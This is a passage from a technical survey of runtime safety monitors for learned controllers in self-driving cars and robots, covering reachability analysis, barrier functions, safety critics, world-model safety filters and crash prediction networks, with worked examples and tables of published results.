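The function f gives the direction and speed of the state's motion. H is the best rate of change in the value that the controller can guarantee under the worst disturbance. Like the minimum in the grid rule, the term V − g(x) keeps the value from exceeding the present distance from harm.

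For a car that can brake with deceleration a and has unlimited time, the solution is V = d − v²/(2a), where d is again the gap. Under full braking, V stays constant because the gap and the remaining braking distance shrink at the same rate. The boundary V = 0 is the hand-written rule's braking line without the reaction delay. If the disturbance can reduce the deceleration, as a wet road does, the controller has to plan for the lower value.

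### Barrier functions

With a barrier function, engineers can propose a set of states and prove that the system cannot leave it, without computing the largest possible safe set. The function B is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. For a fixed controller, *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions* (Qin, Weng and Gao, 2022) requires B to increase over time wherever it equals zero, so a system that reaches the boundary turns back inside.

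If the controller is not fixed, at least one available action at the boundary of the safe set must keep the system inside the set, and the monitor permits only such actions. Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024) show in *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes* that barrier functions and Hamilton–Jacobi values both limit the actions in this way.

For the car, B = d − v²/(2a) works. A common requirement is that B may fall no faster than γB, where the engineers choose γ. This limits the acceleration u to

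$$u \le -a + \frac{\gamma a B}{v}$$

With γ = 0.5 per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s with a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s² may hold its speed but not accelerate at a gap of 80 m. At the same speed, it must brake with at least 2.5 m/s² at 60 m and with the full 5 m/s² at 40 m. The monitor therefore slows the car gradually instead of switching straight to full braking.

Finding a suitable B is hard for a complicated system. Qin and colleagues trained a neural network to serve as the barrier for neural controllers that keep a car on a path. They then tried to prove the boundary condition piece by piece, and succeeded for 99 per cent of the boundary in a simple vehicle model, 86 per cent in a model with inertia and sideways slip, and 91 per cent in the driving simulator TORCS. The car might leave the safe region through the unproven parts, so they also worked backwards from those parts to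 let a monitor alert a human operator before the car reaches one.

### Why the cost grows so fast

The standard way to solve the Hamilton–Jacobi equation is to divide each variable into steps and compute a value for every combination. With N steps per variable and n variables, there are N^n values. Givens and colleagues used 81 steps for each of three variables in a problem with two aircraft, or 531,441 combinations. At the same resolution, six variables give about 280 billion, and the 13 variables of their quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, give more than 10^24. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) states that such grid methods are accurate for small systems, typically those with fewer than six variables, but impractical for larger ones.

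For some systems, the computation can be split into smaller problems. Bansal and colleagues describe exact results for a quadrotor model with ten variables, obtained by solving overlapping subsystems separately. Where an exact split is impossible, engineers can treat a variable that links two parts as a disturbance. The computed unsafe set can still include every state that is truly unsafe, but it also includes some safe states.

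Neural networks can also replace the grid. DeepReach trains a network to satisfy the equation at randomly chosen points, and *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports results with a related approach on test problems with up to 80 dimensions. A network never satisfies the equation perfectly, and Givens and colleagues point out that DeepReach penalises errors in both directions equally, even though a value that is too high can make an unsafe state look safe and one that is too low only causes false alarms.

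Their own method, ConDR, trains the network towards values slightly below the true ones. They tested it on the two-aircraft problem with six variables, where they could check the answers against an exact solution. The rate of unsafe states classified as safe fell from 1.23 per cent with DeepReach to 0.06 per cent with ConDR, while the rate of safe states classified as unsafe rose from 0.32 to 0.65 per cent. They then used each network as a monitor in simulated flights that started from states verified as safe. Against an aircraft that always turned towards the other, 3.4 per cent of flights ended in a collision with DeepReach and 2.1 per cent with ConDR. Against an opponent trained to behave as badly as possible, the figures were 9.8 and 7.8 per cent. A low error rate on individual states did not prevent all collisions, perhaps because a flight near the boundary passes through many states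 where an error matters.

### Neural predictive monitoring

Neural predictive monitoring does the exact calculation at the design stage. Bortolussi and colleagues sample thousands of states and label each one with a slow, reliable program. They use a simulator for deterministic systems and dReal, a solver that checks whether the system could reach an unsafe state within the time limit, for the others. If dReal cannot decide, they label the state unsafe. A small neural network trained on these labels replaces the slow program during operation.

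The network makes some mistakes, so the monitor also estimates how far to trust each answer. It compares the new state with labelled examples held back from training and calculates two scores. Confidence is low if the opposite label would fit almost as well, and credibility is low if the state looks unlike the examples. A second classifier learns which scores tend to accompany errors and rejects answers with those scores. The designers can then have the system switch to the fail-safe mode or run the slow program on that state.

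Bortolussi and colleagues tested the method on six simulated systems, with 10,000 test states for each:

| System | Variables | Unsafe condition | Accuracy | Answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | more than 45° from upright | 99.55% | 5.37% |
| Spiking neuron | 2 | voltage below the resting range | 99.79% | 3.95% |
| Triple water tank | 3 | a water level outside its range | 99.81% | 4.40% |
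| Cruise controller | 4 | at least 1 m/s below the set speed | 99.88% | 3.63% |
| Artificial pancreas | 6 | blood glucose of 3.9 mmol/L or less | 99.64% | 4.97% |
| Helicopter | 29 | altitude of zero or less | 99.43% | 6.12% |

The rejection rule caught every error in five of the systems and about 97 per cent of those in the helicopter, but most of the answers it rejected were correct. For the cruise controller, the monitor rejected about 363 answers to catch 12 errors. To reduce these false rejections, the researchers labelled more states of the kind the monitor had rejected and retrained it. In one run, this reduced rejection rates from 3.46–6.75 per cent to 0.51–4.52 per cent and raised average accuracy to 99.82 per cent. Adding the same number of random states helped much less.

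One check took between 1.4 and 4 milliseconds, whereas dReal needed about 0.9 seconds per state for the cruise controller and 2.4 seconds for the water tanks. The time per check depends on the number of held-back examples, not on how complicated the system is. Checks were slowest for the helicopter, for which the researchers had labelled five times as many states as for each of the other five systems.

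Harm may still be avoidable in a state labelled unsafe. In the artificial pancreas, for example, the model keeps insulin at its basal rate, so "unsafe" means that blood glucose will fall too low if nobody changes the dose. A warning is useful only if it comes early enough for the fail-safe mode to work, and that depends on the time limit. For the network on the braking grid that brakes only at gaps of 2 or less, a monitor with a limit of one step would flag only three states, and in all three the crash is already unavoidable. With a limit of three steps, it would flag all seven states from which this network crashes, including the three from which immediate braking still helps.

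### When the model is wrong

The accuracy figures for neural predictive monitoring measure how well the network agrees with the simulator or dReal, not whether the model matches the real system. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, note that even an exact check is only as accurate as the model. If the model assumes a dry road, even a network that reproduces the model's labels perfectly will miss hazards on a wet one.

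Allowing for disturbances in the model can cover part of this error. A wider bound on the disturbances covers more of it but also makes more states unsafe. Suppose the engineers allow for one step in which the car tries to brake but its speed does not fall. In the worst case this is the first step, and the car travels an extra v cells, so it needs a gap of v(v+1)/2. The number of unsafe states on the grid rises from 4 to 10, including every state at speed 3. If the brakes may fail at every step, all 18 states in which the car is moving become unsafe.

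One reason for this loss is that worst-case analysis ignores how likely a disturbance is. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, therefore compute the probability of harm under a given controller π:

$$\Pr(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\,\Pr(s')$$

T is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, and the probability of harm is 1 in states where harm has already happened. Suppose the controller always tries to brake on the grid, and each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of failing. From gap 3 at speed 3, three attempts in a row must succeed to avoid a crash, so the probability of a crash is about 27 per cent. From gap 5 at speed 1, a crash requires six failures in a row, and the probability of that is one in a million. A worst-case analysis that allows repeated failures labels both states unsafe.

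Katz and colleagues applied the method to neural networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. They divided the states into cells and assumed the worst action the network could choose anywhere in each cell, so their estimates err on the high side. The probabilities in T still come from a model, and if those probabilities are wrong, an estimate can be too low.

ConDR has a safety margin ε, which sets how far the network's values should lie on the safe side of the equation. Givens and colleagues proved that a network that keeps this margin everywhere still errs on the safe side if the model error, expressed as its effect on H, is no larger than ε. They also simulated model error by making the pursuing aircraft faster and the other one slower than the monitor assumed, by the same percentage. Collision rates stayed roughly level until that percentage was about as large as ε and then rose. Larger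 margins tolerated larger errors, but the computed unsafe set matched the true one less closely.

Engineers therefore need to know roughly how wrong the model can be before they choose the bound. Bansal and colleagues describe a method that updates the bound from data collected during operation. The monitor intervenes when the system approaches the computed boundary, and also when new measurements reduce confidence in the model. In one experiment, a quadrotor learning to fly backed away from a strong disturbance that the researchers introduced during the flight. Such a monitor can correct its model only after a disturbance starts to affect the measurements, so the original margin has to keep the system safe until then.

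## Learning a hazard map from simulated crashes

The backward calculation needs a formula for how the system moves, and it takes too much computation when the state has many variables. Engineers may still have a simulator, in which an agent can crash as often as necessary without hurting anyone. They can use the record of these crashes to estimate a learned hazard map, a function that assigns a degree of danger to each state, or to each combination of state and action.

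### The 2018 proposal

Shafaei and colleagues proposed such a map in 2018. In their example, a self-driving car has to change lanes while the position of another car on its left makes a collision possible but unlikely. A standard neural network outputs only the most likely class, so its output can omit the small chance of a collision.

One proposal is to let a reinforcement-learning agent explore a simulator, including its bad outcomes. At each step, the agent observes the state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r, which is negative if the outcome is bad. The steps form a list of triples (s, a, r). The rewards determine whether a situation counts as high, medium or low risk, so nobody has to label it by hand. During operation, the monitor checks each input against the list before the learned component processes it, and triggers the fail-safe mode if the input belongs to the dangerous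 part of the list.

Shafaei and colleagues proposed this method but did not test it. They expect it to work in other applications once engineers have tuned the agent, and they see an advantage in being able to choose rewards that reflect human ideas of danger. They do not specify the boundaries between the three risk levels. They also do not explain how the monitor should match a camera image to a recorded state, even though the same image almost never occurs twice. On the braking grid, the monitor has the exact state, so we can work out what the list would contain without solving the matching problem.

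### How the agent drives

An agent that always holds its speed crashes from every state in which the car is moving, which is 18 of the 24 states. The exact calculation gives only 4 states from which a crash is unavoidable, so a monitor using this agent's map would reject 14 states from which the car could still stop. The record of the agent's crashes is accurate, but it contains no information about what would have happened if the agent had braked.

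| Agent's behaviour | States from which it crashes |
|---|---|
| Acts at random | 24 |
| Holds its speed | 18 |
| Brakes only at gaps of 2 or less | 7 |
| Always brakes | 4 |

The random agent crashes from every state because, even from a standstill, it sooner or later accelerates into the obstacle.

An agent that learns from its crashes gradually starts to behave like the one that always brakes. Its crash records still include those from early in training, when it drove badly, and these make harmless states look dangerous. Discarding the early records leaves few examples of danger, a shortage that Saunders and colleagues also had in *Pong*.

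The agent can also brake better than the real fail-safe mode, and its map then marks too few states as unsafe. If the agent brakes perfectly in the simulator but the fail-safe mode loses one step before the speed starts to fall, there are 10 unsafe states, as in the earlier calculation with one failed braking step. The agent's map marks only 4 of them, so the monitor misses the other 6.

### What the score measures

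Each reward in the list is for a single step. If the only penalty is for crashing, it appears only in the last step before the crash, although the mistake may have happened earlier. Of the grid's 60 combinations of state and action, 24 lead to a crash that no later braking can prevent, but only 15 of them do so in the same step. A map made from the raw rewards would miss the other 9.

Reinforcement learning usually deals with such delays by adding up all later rewards and giving less weight to distant ones:

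$$V(s) = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here r_1 is the reward in the next step, and the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward for a crash is −1 and γ is 0.9. An agent that holds its speed at gap 5 and speed 1 crashes in the sixth step, which gives a score of −0.9⁵, or −0.59. At gap 5 and speed 3, it crashes in the second step and the score is −0.9. Both crashes are certain, so the scores differ only because one happens sooner. If engineers grouped the states by score, they could put the slower car's state in the medium-risk group.

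The score also combines time and probability in one number, so a certain crash in the 21st step scores about −0.12, the same as a 12 per cent chance of a crash in the next step. The fail-safe mode has plenty of time to act in the first case and almost none in the second.

Adjusting the boundary between risk levels doesn't solve the problem either, because a state where braking prevents a crash can have the same score as one where it doesn't. With the agent that holds its speed, gap 0 at speed 1 and gap 0 at speed 3 both score −1, because the car crashes in the next step. Braking prevents the crash at speed 1 but not at speed 3.

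Most driving agents also receive rewards for making progress, which can hide danger. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 for each cell it covers without crashing. At gap 2 and speed 3, a crash is already unavoidable, but by braking the agent covers two more cells and earns 1 before the crash subtracts 0.9, leaving a total of 0.1. A car standing safely at gap 0 can earn nothing, so its best score is 0, which is lower than the score of the car that is certain to crash. Raising the crash penalty to 10 would correct the order here. To set the penalty high enough in a larger problem, engineers would have to know how much reward an agent can collect before a crash.

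### Actions and states missing from the check

At gap 1 and speed 2, the car can brake to gap 0 at speed 1 and then stop. If it holds its speed, it crashes immediately. The list can contain both actions with different rewards, but in the 2018 design the monitor checks the input before the learned component chooses an action, so the check has to assume one.

The monitor rejects 16 of the 24 states if it rates each by the worst action the network could take, but only the 4 from which a crash is unavoidable if it rates each by the best. The other 12 of those 16 states, half of the grid, are safe or unsafe depending on what the network does next. The Simplex rule avoids having to guess by checking the action the network proposes.

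The list can also be incomplete. Suppose the agent starts every run at gap 5 and holds its speed. At speed 2 it passes through gaps 5, 3 and 1 but never 4, 2 or 0. Over all four speeds, it visits only 12 of the 24 states, and it never visits three of the four from which a crash is unavoidable. If missing entries count as safe, the monitor accepts these three. If they count as unsafe, the monitor also rejects nine harmless states. A neural network can estimate the missing entries by extrapolating from the recorded states, but its estimates are least reliable where the agent has never been.

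### Learning the safety value by trial and error

One remedy is to replace the sum of rewards with the safety value from the backward calculation, which is the closest the system comes to harm if it acts as well as possible. This value excludes progress, and it doesn't depend on how the agent drove while exploring, provided that the agent tried the relevant actions. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to learn it by reinforcement learning.

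The obstacle was that the usual learning methods need an equation with a single solution. For a car that stands at gap 3 and stays there, the rule from the backward calculation becomes V = min{3, V}, which holds for every number up to 3. A program that starts with a wrong guess may never correct it. The discounted version is

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min\{\,h(s),\ \max_{a} V(f(s,a))\,\}$$

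where h(s) is the present distance from harm and f(s,a) is the next state, as before. With γ = 0.9, the equation for the standing car is V = 0.3 + 0.9·min{3, V}, and only V = 3 satisfies it. Mathematicians call the update a contraction mapping, which means that each repetition brings any two guesses closer together. The agent does not need a formula for f, because it can observe the next state in the simulator. Fisac and colleagues compared the learned values with exact solutions to check the method and applied it to simulated systems with up to 18 variables.

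*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step, and states that the solution approaches the exact safety value as γ approaches 1. A low γ can make a dangerous state look safe. At gap 2 and speed 3, where a crash is certain, the exact value is −1. The discounted value is still negative with γ = 0.9, at −0.61, but rises to +0.75 with γ = 0.5. Even if the learning works perfectly, this form of discounting can only raise the value, because it mixes in the present gap, which is never smaller than the smallest gap still to come. The resulting errors are therefore all missed hazards. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises some earlier discounted versions for changing what the value means. It proposes another equation, whose boundary between safe and unsafe states closely matched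 exact solutions in numerical experiments.

Learning the values also takes a lot of experience. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this makes it hard to guarantee safety when the agent learns on the real system with a limited number of attempts.

### Safety critics

A safety critic estimates the probability of harm instead of the distance from it. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one for robots that must not fall over or drop objects. Such failures are easy to recognise when they happen, although the conditions that lead to them are hard to write down. In simplified form, the critic satisfies

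$$Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,Q(s',a')\,]$$

where I(s) is 1 if the failure has happened and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, a′ is the next action and E is the average over what may happen. Each score belongs to a state and an action together, so the monitor can judge the action that the learned component proposes.

The score still depends on the agent that chooses a′. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that with data from a random, unsafe agent, even a cautious action can look dangerous because reckless actions follow it. For example, braking at gap 1 and speed 2 takes the car to gap 0 at speed 1. If the agent then holds its speed, it crashes, and the data link the braking to the crash as well. They therefore train the critic on data from an agent that the critic itself restricts. Once the critic blocks holding the speed at gap 0, the agent has to brake there,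 and the earlier braking no longer leads to a crash in the new data.

They train the critic in an environment where failures do no harm, then use it to constrain an agent that is learning a new task. In simulated navigation, four-legged walking and handling objects with a robot hand, they report substantially fewer safety incidents than with standard methods.

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) use a critic to switch between two learned policies, or rules for choosing actions, much as a Simplex monitor switches between two controllers. A task policy pursues the reward, and a recovery policy takes over when the critic's risk score for the proposed action exceeds a threshold. Since the task policy learns only from rewards and the recovery policy only from the risk score, no one has to decide how much progress is worth a crash. The critic's training starts with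 recorded failures, which engineers can collect under supervision, so the robot doesn't have to discover every hazard itself. Thananjeyan and colleagues also show that with a discount of 1 the score is the true probability of a future failure. With a lower discount, a low score can again mean either that harm is distant or that it is unlikely.

The Recovery RL paper compares its method with five earlier ones in six simulated tasks and on a physical robot that avoided obstacles using camera images. By the paper's measure, Recovery RL's trade-off between successes and violations was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's in simulation and 3 times better on the robot.

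*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) handles poorly explored states by deliberately overestimating the probability of failure. This reduces missed hazards but causes more false alarms. Without a known model of the system, the method aims to lower the probability of failure in each episode rather than guarantee complete safety.

### Learning danger from images

On the grid, the monitor receives the gap and speed. For many robots, nobody can list the variables that matter, let alone measure them. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot lifting an open bag of sweets. A formula for the distance to a spill would have to describe the soft bag, the sweets and the gripper, but a person can easily see in a picture whether sweets have spilled.

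The method starts with a world model, a learned simulator made of neural networks. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and another network predicts how the latent state changes after each action. A classifier then learns from labelled images to recognise harm that has already happened. An agent then learns the discounted safety value by acting inside the world model, so this stage needs no further crashes on the real robot.

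Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that drives at a constant 1 m/s and has to steer around a round obstacle. They trained the world model on 2,000 drives with random steering. The problem has only three variables, so they could calculate the exact answer and compare it with two learned monitors, one given the true position and the other given images and the car's heading:

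| | True position | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states accepted | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| Safe states rejected | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Runs in which the learned fail-safe policy avoided the obstacle | 246 of 250 | 240 of 250 |

The percentages are calculated from the published shares of correct and incorrect answers. The image-based monitor missed fewer hazards but raised more false alarms, so not having direct access to the position did little harm overall. Its fail-safe policy did slightly worse. All 250 runs started from states in which the exact solution avoids the obstacle.

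The result depended on the training data. When the researchers trained a world model only on drives that went straight or turned left, the monitor classified states as unsafe if the car had to turn right to avoid the obstacle. Like the constant-speed map on the grid, this map reflected a limitation of the exploring agent. The missing data caused false alarms here but can also cause missed hazards. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that world models can hallucinate outcomes in situations they have not learned about. If the training data never show the robot entering a dangerous area, the model may predict a harmless outcome there.

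In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. It could touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected harm only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. The safety value became negative at step 14, when they had just begun to tip and the robot could no longer save them. The researchers then ran the arm from 50 starting positions with different monitors:

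| Monitor | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Learned safety value | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The safety critic followed the method of Srinivasan and colleagues but used the same world model and failure classifier as the safety value. The safety value worked better here, although 20 per cent of its runs still ended in failure, compared with 22 per cent for the critic. With 50 runs for each monitor, that is a difference of one run. The monitors differed more in how much useful work they allowed.

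For the bag of sweets, the researchers recorded 1,300 attempts on a real robot, including 1,000 with random actions and 150 in which sweets spilled, and labelled the images by hand. They tested the monitor on a controller that had learned a bad way of lifting the bag and often spilled about 85 per cent of the contents on its own. With the monitor, some runs still spilled sweets, but all except one of these lost less than 5 per cent. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfectly solved value would provide assurance only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

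The failure classifier normally fixes what counts as harm before the robot starts work. *AnySafe* (2025) trains the monitor with many different images as examples of harm, so that an operator can later specify what to avoid by giving the monitor an image.

### When the latent state leaves out the danger

A monitor that works on a latent state can use only the information the encoder keeps. Suppose an encoder for the braking grid kept the speed but lost the gap. To catch all four unsafe states, the monitor would have to reject every state at speeds 2 and 3, including 8 of the 20 safe ones. Training the monitor better would not help, because the safe and unsafe states at each of those speeds would have the same latent state.

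Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, divided latent states and actions into cells of similar cases and calculated the overlap, the share of safe cases whose cell also contains a dangerous one. A monitor that gives one answer per cell and catches every recorded hazard must reject all of these safe cases, so the overlap is the lowest false alarm rate it can have on the recorded data.

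In the simulation, a ball had to reach a goal in a maze without touching the walls or a block. The ball's position and speed came from separate measurements, but the block appeared only in the camera images. The researchers collected 3,000 episodes of random movement and compared three ways of using the safety labels. The first was to train a classifier on the latent state of a finished world model, the second was to include the labels in the world model's training, and the third was to train a separate encoder on the labels alone. They set each monitor's threshold so that it accepted about 2 per cent of all hazards as safe.

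| Use of the safety labels | Overlap | Safe actions rejected | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Labels in the world model's training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a monitor, the ball also reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals, but 37 per cent of all episodes ended at a wall and 11 per cent at the block. With the separate encoder, the last two figures fell to 6 and 1 per cent.

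To find out why the other monitors rejected so much, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one and dangerous in the other. The monitor built on the finished world model gave the same answer to both scenes in every pair. Its encoder had received images of the block but had not kept the block's position, presumably because it had learned to predict movement rather than danger. When safety labels were added to the world model's training, the monitor distinguished the two scenes in only 10 per cent of the pairs, compared with 86 per cent for the monitor with a separate encoder.

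These results also show that an average can hide a weakness in handling one type of hazard. The monitor on the finished world model met the 2 per cent limit for all hazards together, but accepted 15 per cent of those caused by the block. The comparison covers only one maze and one world model, so the difference may be larger or smaller in other systems.

### Crash prediction networks

The same research group in Munich followed its 2018 proposal with a simpler design. In *Monitoring Safety of Autonomous Vehicles with Crash Prediction Network*, Nair, Shafaei and colleagues (2019) replaced the list of rewards with a neural network that predicts whether a proposed action will lead to a crash. They suggested giving it the perception system's output, the car's planned path, the expected paths of obstacles and the history of earlier crashes. The presentation reported no results and left open how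 well one learned system can supervise another.

Nair, Shafaei and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of “Crash Prediction Networks” (CPN) for Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, tested the idea with camera images alone. A reinforcement-learning agent drove in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic, and the researchers stored what it saw, what it did and whether it crashed. The network learned to classify each combination of image and action as safe or unsafe. During operation, it checks the action that the driving component proposes, whereas the original input check had to guess the action. The labels depend on crashes and not on rewards, so a reward for progress cannot mask the danger of an action.

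The researchers considered only crashes that the car can avoid by changing its action when danger is imminent. This makes the labels depend less on how the agent drives afterwards, but it leaves out mistakes that make a crash unavoidable several steps later. On the grid, a network that marked only actions that cause an immediate crash would miss 9 of the 24 fatal combinations, as the list of raw rewards does. Simulated traffic moves in much smaller steps than the car on the grid, so a very short warning may come too late for the car to brake.

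The researchers trained the network on 18,000 images, 12,000 safe and 6,000 unsafe. They tested it on 6,000 safe and 3,000 unsafe images from two simulated towns that did not appear in the training data. They converted the images, taken by three cameras on the bonnet, to greyscale and reduced them to 84 by 84 pixels. The network rejected any action with a danger score above 0.6.

One version of the network received a single frame. In a preliminary test with stationary obstacles only, it was right in 79 per cent of cases, which the researchers judged too low for practical use. A later version received the last ten frames, from which it could work out how the car and other vehicles were moving. The main test included moving cars and two-wheelers:

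| Network | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 0.57 | 0.77 | 80% |
| Single frame, double penalty for missed crashes in training | 0.68 | 0.74 | 81% |
| Ten frames | 0.74 | 0.87 | 88% |

Recall is the share of unsafe cases that the network rejects, and precision is the share of its rejections that are correct. The single-frame network missed about 1,290 of the 3,000 unsafe cases, and the ten-frame network missed about 780, which is still about one in four. Motion evidently helps, as the braking example suggests, because a single picture can show the gap but not the speed. The ten-frame network's accuracy was 88 per cent, but a monitor that accepted every action would have been right in 67 per cent of cases.

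The ten-frame network took ten times as long as the single-frame network to produce an output, and the car keeps moving during that time. If a single-frame check took 10 milliseconds, a ten-frame check would take 100, and a car at 20 m/s would travel another 1.8 m before the brakes could act.

The researchers then tested the ten-frame network on 3,000 images with clear weather and 3,000 with rain, which the training data did not include. In rain, recall fell from 0.75 to 0.45, so the network missed more than half of the unsafe cases. Precision fell only from 0.88 to 0.79. Most alarms were still correct, so someone who looked only at the alarms would hardly notice that the monitor was missing many more unsafe cases.

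To detect such situations, Nair and colleagues added an estimate of uncertainty. They used a method called MC dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and repeats the prediction several times. If the answers vary widely, the network is uncertain. They applied this to the single-frame network and measured the average variance:

| Images | Uncertainty | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
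|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 0.0139 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 94% |
| Clear weather, new towns | 0.0163 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 80% |
| Rain | 0.0212 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 62% |

The uncertainty rose by about 30 per cent in rain, which suggests that it can indicate a change in conditions. It was a poor guide to the change from the training set to new towns, where it rose by only 17 per cent although recall fell from 0.90 to 0.57. The paper gives averages for whole sets of images and does not show whether the network was more uncertain when it was wrong. A monitor would need that information to decide whether to trust a particular answer.

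Rain had the opposite effect on this network from the one it had on the ten-frame network. This network caught more of the unsafe cases than in clear weather, but more than half of its alarms were false. The published figures imply that about a third of the rainy images were unsafe, so accepting every action would have been right more often than the network was. Repeating the predictions also made the network ten times slower.

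The original plan was to combine many networks with different sensors by voting, so that one could compensate for another's errors. The only combination evaluated was a weighted average of the single-frame and ten-frame networks, both with uncertainty estimates. Its accuracy was 83.3 per cent, compared with 82.8 for the ten-frame network alone, but its recall was 0.62 instead of 0.63. Both networks used the same cameras, so the test provides little evidence about adding laser or speed measurements.

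Nair and colleagues also suggest collecting data from live driving and retraining the network at regular intervals as conditions change. Live driving would provide plenty of rainy images but should provide very few crashes. The monitor makes this shortage worse because when it blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have caused a crash. A correct alarm and a false one can therefore leave the same record, and engineers would have to replay the blocked actions in a simulator to tell them apart. The new labels would again depend on how well the simulator represents the road.

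## Unfamiliar inputs, wrong outputs and hazardous states

The ten-frame crash prediction network missed more than half of the unsafe cases in rain, which its training data did not include. In those missed cases, an unfamiliar image, a wrong output and a car in danger occurred together. Each can also occur without the other two, so a monitor that detects only one of them can miss the others.

### Six cases on the road

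Suppose the learned component is a network that detects obstacles and estimates the distance to each one. Other software uses its output to decide when to brake.

| Case | Image | Output | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a clear day, the network overestimates the gap and the car is about to brake too late | familiar | wrong | dangerous |
| On a clear day, the network takes an animal for a pedestrian and the car stops | familiar | wrong | harmless |
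| On a clear day, the network correctly detects a child running into the road, and the car must brake at once | familiar | correct | dangerous |
| In the first snow of the year, the network estimates a large gap correctly | unfamiliar | correct | harmless |
| In thick fog, the network fails to detect a lorry standing ahead | unfamiliar | wrong | dangerous |
| In strong glare, the network slightly underestimates a large gap | unfamiliar | wrong | harmless |

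The case of the animal comes from Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, a thesis on monitoring learned components.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would raise false alarms for the snow and the glare, and would miss the overestimated gap and the child. A perfect detector of wrong outputs would catch the overestimated gap, but it would also raise a false alarm for the harmless mistake about the animal and miss the child. Only a monitor that detects danger itself would get all six cases right, and it needs information beyond the image.

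Whether an image should be labelled unfamiliar depends on the training data. Whether an output is wrong depends on the particular network, so engineers have to relabel the images after retraining it. Whether the car is in danger depends on its speed, its surroundings and what the rest of the car does with the output.

### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

Engineers cannot collect examples of every unfamiliar input, so they usually train this kind of monitor on normal data alone. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal drives reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the average squared difference between the pixels of an image and its reconstruction serves as a measure of how far the image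 is from the training data. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to the differences measured on normal drives and used it to set the alarm threshold.

They tested the monitor, SelfOracle, in a driving simulator with added darkness, rain and snow, which were absent from the driving networks' training data. Over 72 simulations, it predicted 77 per cent of the crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead. The false alarm rate in normal conditions was 1 per cent. In one example, the reconstruction error was low in sunshine and rose in light rain, when the car no longer followed the centre of the road. It passed the threshold in heavy rain at night, when the car drove off the road. The added weather made the images unfamiliar and also made driving harder, so the result does not show how many failures the monitor would predict on a sunny day.

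A monitor can also look for unfamiliar activity inside the network. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) recorded which neurons in a layer close to the output were active for each training image. Each image produced a pattern such as 001, where 1 means an active neuron and 0 an inactive one. For each class, the monitor stores the patterns of all training images that the network correctly assigned to that class. In operation, it raises a warning if a new image's pattern is not among those stored for the class the network has chosen.

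Exact matching would cause too many warnings, so the monitor also accepts patterns close to a stored one. It measures closeness by the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two patterns differ. With a permitted distance γ of 1, a stored pattern 001 also covers 101, 011 and 000. The monitor keeps the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact data structure whose lookup time grows at most linearly with the number of neurons. Such diagrams can handle a few hundred neurons at most, so for larger layers the researchers monitor only the neurons that most influence the result.

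They tested one network on handwritten digits and another on German traffic signs, where they monitored only the stop sign class:

| Test | γ | Images with a warning | Share of warnings for which the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% |
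| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

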